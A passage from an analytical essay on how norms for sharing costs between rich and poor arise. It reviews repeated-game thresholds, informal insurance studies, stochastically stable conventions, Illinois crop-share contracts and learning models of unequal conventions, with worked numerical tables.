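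In the fixed-income version of Game A, no degree of patience could sustain full giving once one player had 80% of the income. With full mobility, logarithmic utility and a pot that doesn't grow, the patience threshold for sharing everything falls as incomes become more unequal, from 0.96 when they are 60 and 40 to 0.80 at 75 and 25 and 0.56 at 90 and 10. A rich member who may be poor next year has much more to lose if giving breaks down than one whose income is secure.

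### Choosing the rule that needs the least patience

So far, β has been taken as given. To explain where it comes from, Juan-Bartroli and Muñoz-Sobrado suppose that people differ in patience. If F is the distribution of discount factors, a fraction 1 − F(δ*) of people are patient enough to keep a rule with threshold δ*. They assume that the rule that the most groups can keep will spread, which should be the one with the lowest threshold. All members of a group must be patient enough, but this doesn't change which rule spreads, because a lower threshold makes that more likely for groups of any size.

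They then search for the winning β at each level of inequality and mobility. In their results, it rises with inequality at first, falls when inequality is high, and is lower when mobility is higher. They explain that a steep rule draws larger transfers from high earners, which helps while incomes are fairly close but burdens the top earner too heavily when the gaps are wide. People who change places often are willing to share without a steep rule.

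The weak point is the criterion itself. Suppose the two members with 0.75 and 0.25 use a proportional rule, and compare different sizes of the common share:

| Share of income each gives | Patience threshold | Portion of the possible insurance gain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 100% |
| Half | 0.70 | 78% |
| A tenth | 0.62 | 21% |
| Almost nothing | Tends to 0.60 | Tends to 0 |

A rule that requires smaller gifts is easier to keep. The first units that move from rich to poor do the most good, and each further unit does less, while the gain from cheating keeps growing. A group whose members share a hundredth of their income would therefore outlast one whose members share half, and by this criterion sharing a hundredth would become the norm. This problem did not arise in the linear game with fixed incomes, because the size of the gifts did not affect the threshold.

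The criterion does not measure how well off a rule leaves the people who keep it, although groups that copy their neighbours would presumably notice. If groups instead had discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a rule spread in proportion to the number of groups that can keep it times the insurance gain it brings, the winning proportional rule would require about 65% of income. This figure is only an illustration, since it depends on the assumed spread of patience, but it shows how much the answer depends on leaving out the benefits.

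Also, groups may not keep a rule even when they could. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled 15 experimental papers, covering 2,415 participants and about 157,000 choices, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this two-player game, each player gains by cheating whatever the other does. Participants cooperated more when theory allowed it, but most cooperated only when cooperating was a good choice even for somebody unsure what the other player would do. At a rule's patience threshold, a member who is certain that everyone else will keep the rule is just willing to keep it too, and the slightest doubt is enough to change their mind. The rule that most groups could keep may therefore not be the one they follow.

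### Which rules the family contains

By the usual definition, every β above 0 gives a progressive rule, so the family contains no regressive rules. The authors interpret their results as showing that selection can favour either a regressive or a progressive norm, depending on inequality and mobility, but when the selected β is below 1, selection has favoured a gentler progressive rule.

The same parameter also controls how much the group gives in total. For the pair with incomes of 0.75 and 0.25, with full mobility and logarithmic utility, the family looks like this:

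| β | Rich gives | Poor gives | Total given | Rich and poor end with | Patience threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 50% | 0.77 | 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 0.63 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 56% | 6% | 0.44 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 32% | 0.4% | 0.24 | 0.63 and 0.37 | 0.61 |

At α = 1 the drop is similar, from 1.00 at β = 0 to about 0.61 at β = 1 and 0.21 at β = 4. Raising β makes the rule steeper but also makes it ask for less, so a low threshold at a high β may come from either change. In this example the threshold keeps falling as β grows and approaches 0.50 as the gifts vanish, so the criterion selects no particular β. The paper's own curves, for groups of six with a higher risk-aversion parameter, do rise and fall, but they don't separate selection for steeper rules from selection for rules that ask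 for less.

We can separate the two by fixing the total at half of the group's income and varying only who pays, as in the table for Game A. If the group's income is 100 and each member gives 25, each gets 25 back, so there is no insurance and nobody has any reason to keep the rule. If the rich member gives 30 and the poor member 20, the threshold is 0.77. It falls to 0.70 for both the proportional split of 37.5 and 12.5 and the mildly progressive split of 40 and 10, then rises to 0.74 if the rich member pays all 50. The easiest rule to keep is therefore close to proportional, on the progressive side, whereas in Game A it was the equal-amounts rule.

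This part of the argument holds despite the problem with β. When people share to insure each other and often switch between being rich and poor, selection for rules that are easy to keep pushes away from equal amounts and towards rules under which the rich give at least as large a share of their income as the poor. When they share to build something that benefits everyone equally, mobility makes fairer rules possible but not the easiest to keep.

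The proofs support less than the propositions state. The appendix argues that if the richest member would follow a rule, everyone would, but it uses the payoffs from β = 0, where all members give everything and end up equal. Everybody then values the rule equally, so whoever gains most from cheating is the most tempted to cheat. When a rule leaves members with different amounts, that step needs a further argument. The conclusion still holds for every row of the table above, but it fails for some small proportional rules if people are more averse to being poor than logarithmic utility implies. With utility of −1/c, where c is what a member ends up with, a rich member would follow a very small proportional rule at any δ above 0.27, but a poor member would need 0.53, because even a small gift hurts someone with so little. Juan-Bartroli and Muñoz-Sobrado note in a footnote that their findings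 on which β wins are numerical, and they present them as patterns that hold in their calculations.

Finally, the paper makes an argument about what selection would do but does not model the process. Unlike models of competition between groups, it has no population of groups and no rate at which one group copies another. It also has no way for a new rule to appear, so it addresses whether a rule can persist but not how it emerges.

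### Insurance without contracts

Economists had studied the same motive for decades to explain how people in villages without insurance companies or courts help each other through bad years, but they did not ask about fairness. *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1993) considers two people whose incomes vary at random while their total stays the same. Neither cares about the other, and neither can make a binding promise. Whoever is rich today gives because they are sure to be poor again at some point and will then want help.

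With full mobility, this is nearly the two-member case above, but there is no common pot, and only the person who is rich has to pay. Equal sharing is then possible if

u(½)/(1 − δ) ≥ u(highest income) + δ × V_none

where V_none is the expected value of a life without sharing. For incomes of 0.75 and 0.25 and logarithmic utility, δ has to be at least 0.74. When both members put everything into a pot, the threshold is 0.80, although they end up with exactly the same amounts. A cheat who uses the pot also pockets half of what the poor member paid in, and the poor member's payment served no purpose in the first place. Judged by what it achieves, the rule under which only the rich pay is the better design.

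Kocherlakota also shows that equal sharing is easier to sustain when people are more patient or more averse to risk. Riskier incomes make it easier too, provided that the highest possible income stays the same, since that income determines how tempting it is to leave. The published version, *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1996), shows that sufficiently patient people do best in the long run by sharing fully, and less patient people by sharing only in part.

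*Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) works through an example with two households that normally have the same income. Each year, each household has a one in ten chance of losing half its income. With logarithmic utility and no penalty except the end of the arrangement, the households cannot share anything if δ is below 0.855, and they can eventually share fully if it is above 0.965. Between these values, the best arrangement resembles a loan. The household that suffers a loss gets some help, though less than half of the difference in income, and then pays the other household a steady amount in the following years. The payments continue until one household suffers a loss alone. The old debt is then forgotten, and the household that just suffered the loss becomes the new borrower.

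Under this arrangement, what a household gives depends on both its income and who last needed help. Two households with identical incomes may owe different amounts, and with three income levels, a household that is worse off this year may even have to pay one that is better off. A rule that depends only on current income, such as w^β, leaves some of the possible insurance unused. Village customs about who owes whom a favour could therefore provide some of the insurance that researchers studying giving rules look for in income shares.

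Ligon and colleagues tested the theory on 106 households in three villages in southern India, using six years of income and consumption records. They compared four models: no sharing, complete sharing, partial sharing without memory, and partial sharing with memory of past help. The model with memory fitted best in all three villages. When a household's share of village income changed, its share of village consumption changed by 28% as much in Aurepalle, 12% in Shirapur and 13% in Kanzara. The fitted model gave about 13% in every village, which is close to the response in Shirapur and Kanzara but less than half of that in Aurepalle.

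Recorded income in Aurepalle was between 1.6 and 2.9 times recorded consumption, so either households saved a great deal, which the model rules out, or the survey measured something badly. The model's larger failure is that wealthier households consumed less than it predicts, and the villages were more equal than self-interest alone would make them. The researchers cannot say why. Wealthier households may save more, face social pressure to give that goes beyond insurance, or think that they ought to give.

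A laboratory makes it easier to isolate the motive. In *Informal Risk Sharing in an Infinite-horizon Experiment*, Charness and Genicot (2008) paired strangers and gave each a fixed income. In every round a computer randomly picked one member to receive 200 units more, and then each could send money to the other. Each pair had an 80% chance of continuing to another round in some sessions and a 90% chance in others. The experimenters paid each participant for a single round drawn at the end, so that good and bad rounds could not average out.

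Participants who received the extra 200 sent 24 units on average at 80% and 49 at 90%. The theory predicts this increase, and all three sessions at 90% had higher transfers than any of the three at 80%. People who had been more cautious in an earlier small investment task also sent more, which fits an insurance motive better than simple generosity. Transfers still fell short of the 100 that pairs with equal fixed incomes would have needed to even out their earnings. With logarithmic utility over a round's earnings, participants could have sustained transfers of 100 at any δ above 0.69. Most people are probably less cautious than logarithmic utility implies when about $12 is at stake, so the shortfall may be due more to the small stakes than to a fault in the theory.

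The experiment also combined changing luck with lasting inequality. In half of the matches, both members had a fixed income of 70. In the rest, one had 20 and the other 120 for the whole match, and the 200 still went to one of them at random. Genicot's earlier theoretical work predicts that such inequality should increase sharing for a wide range of preferences, because it makes the poorer member much keener to keep the arrangement and the richer member only slightly less so. But transfers fell. Participants who received the 200 sent 48 on average when fixed incomes were equal. In unequal pairs, the richer member sent 43 and the poorer member 26.

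Charness and Genicot suggest that unequal partners may have felt less like members of one group, or may have found it harder to coordinate. Two people with the same fixed income can easily guess that whoever gets the 200 should share some of it, and that the next lucky one will do the same. If one has a fixed income of 120 and the other 20, they must also settle whether the poorer partner should give as much after a lucky round as the richer one. The insurance models don't explain how people settle this. Kocherlakota explicitly doesn't try to explain how people would reach the arrangements in the model, and the other models also start with a rule that everybody already knows.

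## Learning with occasional mistakes and the convention it selects

Giving rules can also be studied as shared expectations that people learn. Suppose many rich and poor households repeatedly face the same shared project with changing partners. Each household looks at what the other side has been giving, gives whatever is best for itself in response, and occasionally gives a different amount by mistake. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young 1993) showed that people who reason this simply can learn to coordinate. If their mistakes are very rare, they will typically follow one convention almost all the time in the long run.

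The view assumes even less about people than the argument about the richest member does. They don't need to be patient, to care about fairness or to know what anybody else earns. Mistakes can move a group out of any state, including one in which nobody gives, so the view covers how a rule emerges as well as whether it lasts. It also usually selects a single equilibrium where the folk theorem allows many.

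This kind of learning suits projects like Game B, where keeping to a successful split is the best reply even in a single round. In Game A, giving nothing is the best reply whatever others do, so people who learn this way will stop giving. They could keep giving only if they learned whole strategies for the repeated game.

### Counting the mistakes

Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, explains the method with an example about marriage. Each couple must agree on who will own the property. A sole owner gets a payoff of 5 and the other spouse gets 1, while joint owners get 3 each. If the two propose different arrangements, they don't marry and get nothing. People look at what the other sex proposed in the last period and propose whatever has the highest expected payoff. Sometimes they stick to their previous choice out of inertia, and very occasionally they propose something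 at random.

Suppose that by custom the husband owns everything, but a fraction p of the men propose by mistake that the wife should own everything. A woman who follows custom gets 1 with probability 1 − p, and a woman who holds out for sole ownership gets 5 with probability p. Holding out does better on average if 5p is larger than 1 − p, so the custom can be upset if more than one man in six makes this mistake. Joint ownership, which gives men 3, is harder to upset. If p is now the fraction of women who mistakenly offer the husband everything, men do better by holding out for sole ownership only if 5p exceeds 3(1 − p), which takes more than three women in eight.

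With 100 men and 100 women, it takes 17 mistakes to move the society to joint ownership and 38 to move it away. If each person errs independently with a small probability ε, the chance of k simultaneous mistakes is roughly proportional to ε^k. Seventeen at once is very unlikely, but 38 at once is so much less likely that the society spends nearly all its time with joint ownership, which makes that convention stochastically stable. When there are several conventions, one finds the routes to each convention from all the others that require the fewest mistakes, and adds up the mistakes along them. The convention with the smallest total is stochastically stable.

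Lopsided conventions are easy to displace because the people who do badly under them need little encouragement to try something else. Young proves that in games of this kind the selected convention is efficient and comes close to maximising the satisfaction of the least satisfied group, where a group's satisfaction is its payoff as a fraction of the best it could get.

Young had already applied the method to bargaining in another paper of 1993. Two classes of people divide a pie. Each side demands a share and gets it if the demands add up to no more than the whole pie. Otherwise both get nothing. In the long run the division settles close to the Nash bargaining solution, the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains in utility. When the marriage game has many possible arrangements, the same method leads instead to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, in which each side gets the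 same fraction of its best possible payoff. The only difference between the games is that a couple whose proposals differ in any way gets nothing, whereas bargainers who both ask for too little still get what they asked for.

### Two conventions in Game B

The argument about the richest member could not distinguish between the successful splits in Game B, because they all survive a single round. Counting mistakes can distinguish between some of them. The numbers below come from applying Young's method to the game and do not appear in any published study.

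Suppose that people consider only two conventions, the proportional split (the rich player gives 18 and the poor player 6) and equal amounts (12 each). There are four possible outcomes:

| | Poor gives 6 | Poor gives 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Rich gives 18 | 38 and 26 | 38 and 20 |
| Rich gives 12 | 24 and 6 (target missed) | 44 and 20 |

Under the proportional convention, a fraction x of the rich may give 12 by mistake. A poor player who gives 6 then ends with 26 if the partner gives 18 and with 6 if the partner gives 12, or 26 − 20x on average. A poor player who gives 12 always ends with 20. The two choices are equally good when x is 0.3. Above that, the poor start giving 12, the rich then do best by giving 12 too, and the convention changes.

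When the convention is equal amounts and a fraction y of the poor give 6 by mistake, a rich player who gives 12 ends with 44 − 20y on average, and one who gives 18 always ends with 38. These are equal when y is also 0.3. Giving too much by mistake matters much less, since 70% of one side would have to do it before the other side gained by giving less. Each convention therefore falls when 30% of one side gives too little by mistake, so if the two sides are equally numerous, both conventions take the same number of mistakes to upset.

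The tie depends on treating every unit of money as equally valuable. If utility is logarithmic, the fraction of the rich who must err to upset the proportional convention is

x = ln(26/20) / ln(26/6) = 0.262 / 1.466 = 0.18

and the fraction of the poor who must err to upset equal amounts is

y = ln(44/38) / ln(44/24) = 0.147 / 0.606 = 0.24

It now takes fewer mistakes to leave the proportional convention than to leave equal amounts, so equal amounts is stochastically stable. A failed round takes a poor player from 26 to 6 and a rich player from 44 to 24. Both lose 20, but the loss is much worse for the poor player, so poor players are quicker to give more when the other side becomes unreliable. This produces a regressive rule that nobody imposed, in which the poor player gives all their income and the rich player gives a third.

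Game B has eight more equilibria, and leaving them out greatly affects which convention is selected. If players may give any whole number, conventions can change in small steps. When 5% of the rich give 17 instead of 18, a poor player does equally well by giving 7 instead of 6, because the extra unit secures a reward of 20 that would otherwise be lost one time in twenty. Similar mistakes by the poor raise the rich player's gift one unit at a time. At 19 and 5, the rich player gains only 1 by taking part, so if 5% of the poor fail to give, the rich do equally well by giving nothing. Once nobody gives, at least 20% of the rich would have to give 20 at the same time for the poor to start giving again. If players value money linearly, the stochastically stable state of the full game is the one in which nobody gives.

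The equal-amounts rule fails in the full game even with logarithmic utility. A poor player who gives all 12 when the total falls short has nothing left, which is infinitely bad under logarithmic utility. If even a few of the rich sometimes gave 11, the poor would do better to keep their money. The regressive prediction therefore holds only if people choose between the two simple rules and never try amounts in between.

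The prediction would be more robust if the organiser returned everybody's gifts after a failed round, because Young's bargaining model would then apply almost directly. Each player would gain 20 minus their gift from a successful round. The product of the gains is 2 × 14 = 28 for the proportional split and 8 × 8 = 64 for equal amounts, which is the largest product of any split the poor player can afford. Logarithmic utility gives the same answer. In this kind of bargaining, incomes matter only through how much each player values what they gain, and here both players gain the same reward.

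### When people deviate on purpose

In the marriage example, the custom that favours men falls because men propose by mistake to give up their property. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010), in *Evolutionary bargaining with intentional idiosyncratic play*, find this hard to reconcile with history, where the people who challenge a custom usually hope to gain from its replacement. They change one assumption, so that the people who occasionally deviate ask for terms that would leave them better off if everybody adopted them.

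Whether people deviate randomly or deliberately can change which convention is selected. In one example, three contracts pay the two sides 5 and 60, 12 and 20, or 36 and 1. Random mistakes select the middle contract, which gives each side a third of its best payoff. Deliberate deviations select the first, because its two payoffs have the largest product. In the pie-dividing game, both kinds of deviation select the same outcome when the two sides have the same number of people.

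The same holds for the two conventions in Game B. The mistakes that upset the proportional split come from rich players who give too little, and those that upset equal amounts come from poor players who give too little. Players hoping for a better deal would also give too little, so the thresholds of 18% and 24% stay the same whether players do so by accident or in defiance.

The size of each group matters more. Deliberate deviation favours the smaller group, because a quarter of ten people will sometimes deviate in the same round by chance, while a quarter of a thousand people almost never will. In Game B with 100 rich and 300 poor players, the proportional convention falls when 18 rich players deviate, but the equal-amounts convention falls only when 73 poor players do. Even if players value money linearly, the numbers needed are no longer tied, at 30 rich players against 90 poor. With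 logarithmic utility, the proportional rule would win only if the rich outnumbered the poor by more than about 1.35 to 1, as they do in few societies.

*Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* (Hwang, Naidu and Bowles, 2017) shows that the poor's greater numbers can even preserve a convention that wastes resources. Suppose an equal contract pays each side 3 and an unequal one pays the rich 4 and the poor 1. By the paper's formulas, if all deviations are deliberate, 57% of the poor must defy the unequal contract to end it, and 75% of the rich must defy the equal one. If the two groups are the same size, the equal contract lasts longer. If the poor outnumber the rich by more than about 1.3 to 1, the unequal contract lasts longer, although it produces 5 units in total and the equal one produces 6.

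These deviators act independently, so the same calculation would not apply to a union that brought out half the poor on the same day. Population size also matters less in Young's version of the model. If people react to a fixed number of cases they happen to have heard about, instead of to everyone, the number of mistakes needed depends on the size of that sample and not on the size of the population.

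Laboratory evidence suggests that deviations are mostly deliberate. In *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, Hwang, Lim and colleagues had 100 students in Hong Kong play a coordination game with five possible contracts for 200 rounds, in groups with ten players on each side. The students knew their own payoffs but not those of the other side. More than 90% of their choices were best replies to the previous round. In 844 of the 1,012 that were not, the student asked for at least as much as the best reply would have given, as expected if the deviations were deliberate. Students also deviated more when the best reply offered them little.

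That last pattern suggests that people consider how much a deviation would cost them. In the theory of Hwang, Lim and colleagues, if deviations are deliberate and become rarer as they cost more, the contract with the most equal payoffs prevails in the long run. In Game B the payoffs are equal only if the rich player pays all 24, and a rich player does better by giving nothing, so no convention equalises them. Deviating also costs the poor player proportionally more. A poor player who tests the equal-amounts convention by giving 6 loses 14 out of 20, while a rich player who tests the proportional one by giving 12 loses 14 out of 38. On a logarithmic scale the poor player's loss is 2.6 times as large. If people avoid costly experiments, the poor will seldom try to change the equal-amounts convention, even though it takes all they have.

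### When giving costs one side more

In all these games, what people give is separate from what they get, and only what they give is negotiable. Bagnoli and Negroni (2013), in *Egalitarianism*, study a case where norms for both emerge together. Two players each decide whether to invest in a joint venture, such as a hunt, and then bargain over what it yields. Investing costs one player more than the other because they differ in skill. The venture yields most if both invest, less if one does and nothing if neither does.

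If both have invested, they play the demand game from Young's bargaining model. If only one has, the outcome depends on how the society treats property. Under private property, the investor keeps as much of the yield as they like. Under communal property, the investor must propose a division, and if the other player rejects it, both get nothing. Bagnoli and Negroni suggest that the Mbuti of central Africa have an arrangement like the first and the !Kung of the Kalahari one like the second. In each period, some players observe what happened in all the matches, correct their beliefs and switch to a best reply, and a few change at random.

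When a single outcome is stochastically stable, both players invest. How they divide the yield depends on property and costs. The table below applies the paper's formulas to a venture that yields 100 if both invest and 35 if only one does. The low-cost player always pays 5 to invest. Each pair of numbers lists the high-cost player first.

| Cost to the high-cost player | Private property: shares of the yield | Left after costs | Communal property: shares of the yield | Left after costs |
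|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 and 50 | 40 and 45 | 50 and 50 | 40 and 45 |
| 20 | 50 and 50 | 30 and 45 | 55 and 45 | 35 and 40 |
| 25 | 50 and 50 | 25 and 45 | 60 and 40 | 35 and 35 |
| 30 | 50 and 50 | 20 and 45 | No norm evolves | No norm evolves |

Under private property the players always split the yield equally, so the high-cost player bears all of their disadvantage. Under communal property that player can instead stay at home and share the 35 that the other brings back. Some investors may come to believe that the idle player will reject anything less than nearly all of the 35, so the high-cost player can hope for almost that much without any effort. Investing must leave them with at least as much after their cost. Once their cost exceeds 15, an equal split leaves them with less, and the norm that evolves gives them 35 plus their cost. If the two costs together exceed 30, no division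 can satisfy both players, and no norm becomes established.

A day of unpaid road work is harder on a household that lives from hand to mouth than on a comfortable one, so the high-cost player can stand for the poor household. The model then implies that the poor carry a lighter burden where everyone can use the finished road, whoever built it. They get better terms because they can credibly threaten to stay out, even if no one pities them. In the case of the richest member's veto, it was the rich who could credibly threaten to stop giving. Where the rich could build a road alone and keep everyone else off it, the model predicts equal shares, which leaves the poor to bear the difference in costs.

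The result depends on what happens after a partnership fails. *Evolution, Investment, and Bargaining* (2023) examines a similar model in which people whose partnership fails can find a new partner but lose what they invested. In that model, the higher a player's cost, the smaller their share of the yield. A village household cannot easily replace its neighbours, so Bagnoli and Negroni's model is the closer fit for a road, but perhaps not for a business.

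### Half the harvest in Illinois

Economists have found customary shares even where one would expect hard bargaining. Young and Burke (2000), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, analysed 935 contracts from a 1995 survey of Illinois farms in which a landlord provides the land, a tenant farms it, and the two divide the crop. They could agree on any split, and with modern equipment and several hundred acres at stake they had good reason to choose carefully. But nearly all the contracts gave the tenant a half, three fifths or two thirds.

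In the north of the state, about 95% of the contracts split the crop in half. In the south, where the soil is poorer on average, 54% gave the tenant two thirds, 31% gave three fifths and 14% gave half. The difference between north and south makes economic sense, because a tenant on poorer land needs a larger share to earn the same. But the uniformity within each region doesn't, because the best farms in a county are often nearly twice as productive as the worst, and tenants on both still got the same share. Wages can't explain the pattern either, since they were lower in the south, where tenants got more of the crop.

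Young and Burke explain this with a learning model in which landlords occasionally renegotiate. Landlords usually choose a contract that brings in more rent, but they also prefer whatever contract their neighbours use. Their example is an imaginary state where good, medium and poor land yields 85, 70 and 60 per acre and a tenant could earn 32 elsewhere. If landlords cared only about rent, tenants would get 40% of the yield on good land, 50% on medium and 60% on poor. With enough pressure to conform, landlords in the north, which has good and medium land, settle on 50%, and those in the south, which has medium and poor land, settle on 60%. A tenant on good land in the north then earns 42.5 instead of 34, and tenants on identical medium land earn 35 in the north and 42 in the south.

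The Illinois data show the same side effect. In a companion paper, *The Terms of Agricultural Contracts*, Burke and Young (2000) found that tenants' net returns rose sharply with soil quality. Under the fixed share, tenants received part of the extra value that would otherwise have gone to the landowner.

This is good evidence that a simple share can survive for a long time among people who would profit from adjusting it, but weaker evidence for the learning model. The survey located farms only by county, so Young and Burke could not observe whether landlords copied their neighbours, and they assumed the taste for conformity instead of deriving it. Crop sharing also differs from paying for a road because it divides a product between two parties who need each other.

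Still, people who settle on halves and thirds are probably not testing every whole number, so it may be reasonable to compare only a few simple rules in the calculation for Game B. But the simple rule in Illinois was a fixed percentage, which takes more bushels from a good farm than from a poor one, just as a proportional giving rule takes more money from a rich household. Farmers could have settled on a fixed number of bushels, the counterpart of households giving equal amounts, and the model cannot explain why they thought of percentages first.

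### How long is the long run?

If it takes dozens of simultaneous mistakes to overturn a convention, people may never reach the one that the theory selects. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles acknowledge that the expected wait grows exponentially with population size when everyone reacts to everyone else. The next table gives the average number of rounds before enough mistakes coincide to make the other side want to switch, in Game B with two conventions and logarithmic utility. Each player has a 5% chance per round of giving the other convention's amount.

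| Convention | 10 rich and 10 poor players | 100 rich and 100 poor players |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional (18 and 6) | 2 mistakes, about 12 rounds | 18 mistakes, about 450,000 rounds |
| Equal amounts (12 and 12) | 3 mistakes, about 87 rounds | 25 mistakes, about 55 billion rounds |

In the larger society, the theory mainly predicts that people will keep whichever rule they happened to adopt first, so the selected convention doesn't matter to anyone alive. It matters more in the hamlet, which has ten households of each kind. If the households decide once a year, a proportional custom could give way within a generation, while an equal-amounts custom might last for most of a century. If they repair a road only every five years, even the proportional custom takes about sixty years to give way, and some of the rich families may be poor by then.

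Large populations can change conventions faster than the table would lead you to expect, because people mostly react to a few neighbours. A cluster of mistakes can change the convention in one place, and the change can then spread. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles list local interaction among the things that shorten the wait for a new convention. Young and Burke simulated 200 farms, each with eight neighbours, starting from random contracts. Stable regional customs had formed by the time each farm had renegotiated about 1,000 times. Mistakes can also happen together, as when a speech or a scandal changes many minds on the same day. Young argues that this doesn't change which convention wins, as long as each event affects only a small part of the population.

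The theory therefore predicts how common a rule is across many small communities better than it predicts what any one of them will do. In the hamlet in the table, the equal-amounts rule would hold roughly seven eighths of the time, so a survey of many such hamlets would find some with proportional rules.

The Hong Kong experiment shows that a single group can settle on a convention other than the one that would prevail in the long run. Everybody faced the same payoffs and all five sessions settled on a convention, but three chose one contract, one chose a second and one chose a third. Hwang, Lim and colleagues point out that no laboratory session lasts long enough to show which contract would have prevailed. In three pilot sessions, the students could also see the other side's payoffs, and each group settled on the most equal contract within a few rounds, far too soon for accumulated mistakes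 to have led them there.

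## When rich and poor learn separately

People settle on a custom long before rare mistakes can overturn it, and most do so by watching others in a similar position. A poor household can learn little from a rich one's budget, so each class may form its own habit of how much to give. On another view of how giving rules arise, this separate learning by itself tends to produce unequal burdens, even if nobody is greedy or powerful or wants that result.

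### Who gives way first

Suppose that in Game B, rich households give either 18 or 12 and poor households give either 6 or 12. Rich and poor households meet at random, and after each round they copy members of their own class who did better than average, as in replicator dynamics. The figures come from a calculation for this example, not from a published study.

Suppose each class starts evenly split between its smaller and larger gifts. A quarter of the pairs then raise only 18 and lose their gifts. Rich households that give 12 end with 34 on average, while those that give 18 end with 38. Poor households that give 6 end with 16 on average, while those that give 12 end with 20. Because the larger gift leaves households in either class 4 better off on average, both classes begin to give more, and small differences decide which class moves to the larger gift first. Half of all possible starting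 mixtures lead to the proportional rule and half to equal amounts.

If money matters more to people who have little, equal amounts becomes the more common outcome. With logarithmic utility, it wins from about 64% of the starting mixtures. The pull on the poor to give more is three times as strong as the pull on the rich, so poor households switch to 12 quickly. Once enough of them have switched, the rich do best by giving 12 and stop moving towards 18. As with rare mistakes, the poor switch first because a failed round hurts them more.

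Speed of learning can have a similar effect. If money counts equally for everyone but the poor change their habits twice as fast, the equal-amounts rule wins from about 55% of the starting mixtures. Learning faster is a handicap in this case, but when fewer than 30% of each class hold out at the start, both classes gain by trying the smaller gift, and the faster class gets the advantage.

In this example people disagree about how much to give, but they all give something. Copying can only spread what somebody already does, so a society in which nobody gives would stay that way.

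### A label is enough

*Inequality and inequity in the emergence of conventions* (Cochran and O'Connor, 2019) shows that unequal burdens can arise even between groups with the same skills, preferences and resources. The two groups differ only in a visible marker, such as gender or race. A member of each group meets for a joint project, and each chooses to shirk, work or toil, which leaves them with 6, 5 or 4 units of free time. The project succeeds if both work or if one toils while the other shirks. It yields 10 units, and each then demands 4, 5 or 6. If the demands add up to more than 10, neither gets anything from the project.

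After each round, people who did worse than the average of their own group tend to copy those who did better. Cochran and O'Connor ran this process from 100 million random starting mixtures. In a second version, people can make their demand depend on how hard their partner worked. In a third, people in groups of ten choose the best reply to their last ten memories instead of copying. The table shows the share of runs that end in each convention.

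| Convention between the groups | Fixed demands | Demands depend on effort | Small groups with memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work, equal rewards | 20% | 31% | 34% |
| Both work, unequal rewards | 17% | 4% | 23% |
| One toils, equal rewards | 33% | 46% | 22% |
| One toils and gets more | 11% | 3% | 17% |
| One toils and gets less | 19% | 6% | 4% |
| Other outcomes | 0% | 9% | 0% |

One group does more of the work than the other in 63% of runs in the first version, 55% in the second and 43% in the third. Cochran and O'Connor call a convention equitable if people who do the same work get the same reward and people who do more get more. Only 31% of runs in the first version end in an equitable convention, and the figure never rose above 44% in the many other payoffs they tried.

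The game has nine stable conventions if we count those that favor different groups separately, and three of the nine are equitable. Fair conventions therefore arise about as often as they would if a convention were chosen at random. Separate learning removes the usual advantage of fair conventions rather than creating a strong bias against them.

That advantage can be seen in a single population without markers, where everyone ends up working and taking half in 60% of runs. People who can't tell each other apart can be sure of matching their efforts only if they all do the same thing. Once there are two visible groups, a rule that one group works and the other shirks coordinates people just as well.

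Wealth is often visible, so it could serve as the marker. But a marker alone doesn't determine which group does more of the work. Among many villages with classes identical apart from the marker, the rich would do most of the work in about half of those that divide it unequally. A general tendency towards regressive giving, like the one in the surveys of ten countries, requires something that favours the rich in most places, such as the greater harm that failure does to the poor in Game B. The model also doesn't explain how giving begins, because its random starting mixtures already contain people who work. When Cochran and O'Connor made toil more burdensome, about 12% of runs ended with almost everyone shirking and no project.

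### Copying across the class line

Poor households may also copy rich ones. *Climate policies under wealth inequality* (Vasconcelos, Santos, Pacheco and Levin, 2014), reprinted in Vasconcelos's thesis *Emergence and Self-organization of Cooperation* (2016), varies how often this happens. Its players stand for countries deciding whether to cut emissions. The 40 rich players own 2.5 units each and the 160 poor players own 0.625 each, for an average of 1. This roughly matches a world in which the richest fifth of countries produce as much as all the others.

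The players meet in random groups of six, and each gives either a tenth of what they own or nothing. A group has to raise 0.3, which is what three givers of average wealth would contribute. If it falls short, there is a probability r, the risk of disaster, that everyone in it loses everything they have left. If it succeeds, the players keep what they have left but get no other reward.

Players sometimes compare their average payoff with another player's and may copy that player's strategy. They are more likely to copy when the other player's lead is larger. The homophily parameter, h, sets how much players limit their copying to their own class, from 0, where they may copy anyone, to 1, where they copy only their own class. Players also occasionally try a random strategy. The table shows how often groups reach the target.

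| Risk of disaster | Copy anyone (h = 0) | Mostly own class (h = 0.7) | Own class only (h = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 92% | 80% | 21% |

Unequal populations do better than equal ones at every level of risk when people may copy anyone, but they generally do worse when people copy only their own class.

Rich players give more often than poor players. With little or no homophily, 57% of the rich and 46% of the poor give at a risk of 20%, and 78% and 69% at a risk of 30%. Every giver pays a tenth of their wealth, so at a risk of 20% the average rich player gives 5.7% of their wealth and the average poor player 4.6%, which is mildly progressive. When the classes copy only themselves and the risk is 30%, the rich go on giving and the poor largely stop. The burden is then steeply progressive, but most groups can't succeed on rich gifts alone. One rich gift is 0.25,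 so a group without poor givers needs two rich ones, and about two thirds of randomly drawn groups have fewer than two rich members.

The payoffs explain why the poor stop giving first. Both the gift and the possible loss are proportional to wealth, so wealth cancels out, and giving raises a player's expected payoff only if the risk r times the chance that the gift decides the outcome is above 0.1. At a risk of 30%, that chance must be above one in three. A rich player's gift is four times as large as a poor player's, so it decides the outcome more often. The poor therefore have less reason to give, although failure would cost them the same share of their wealth.

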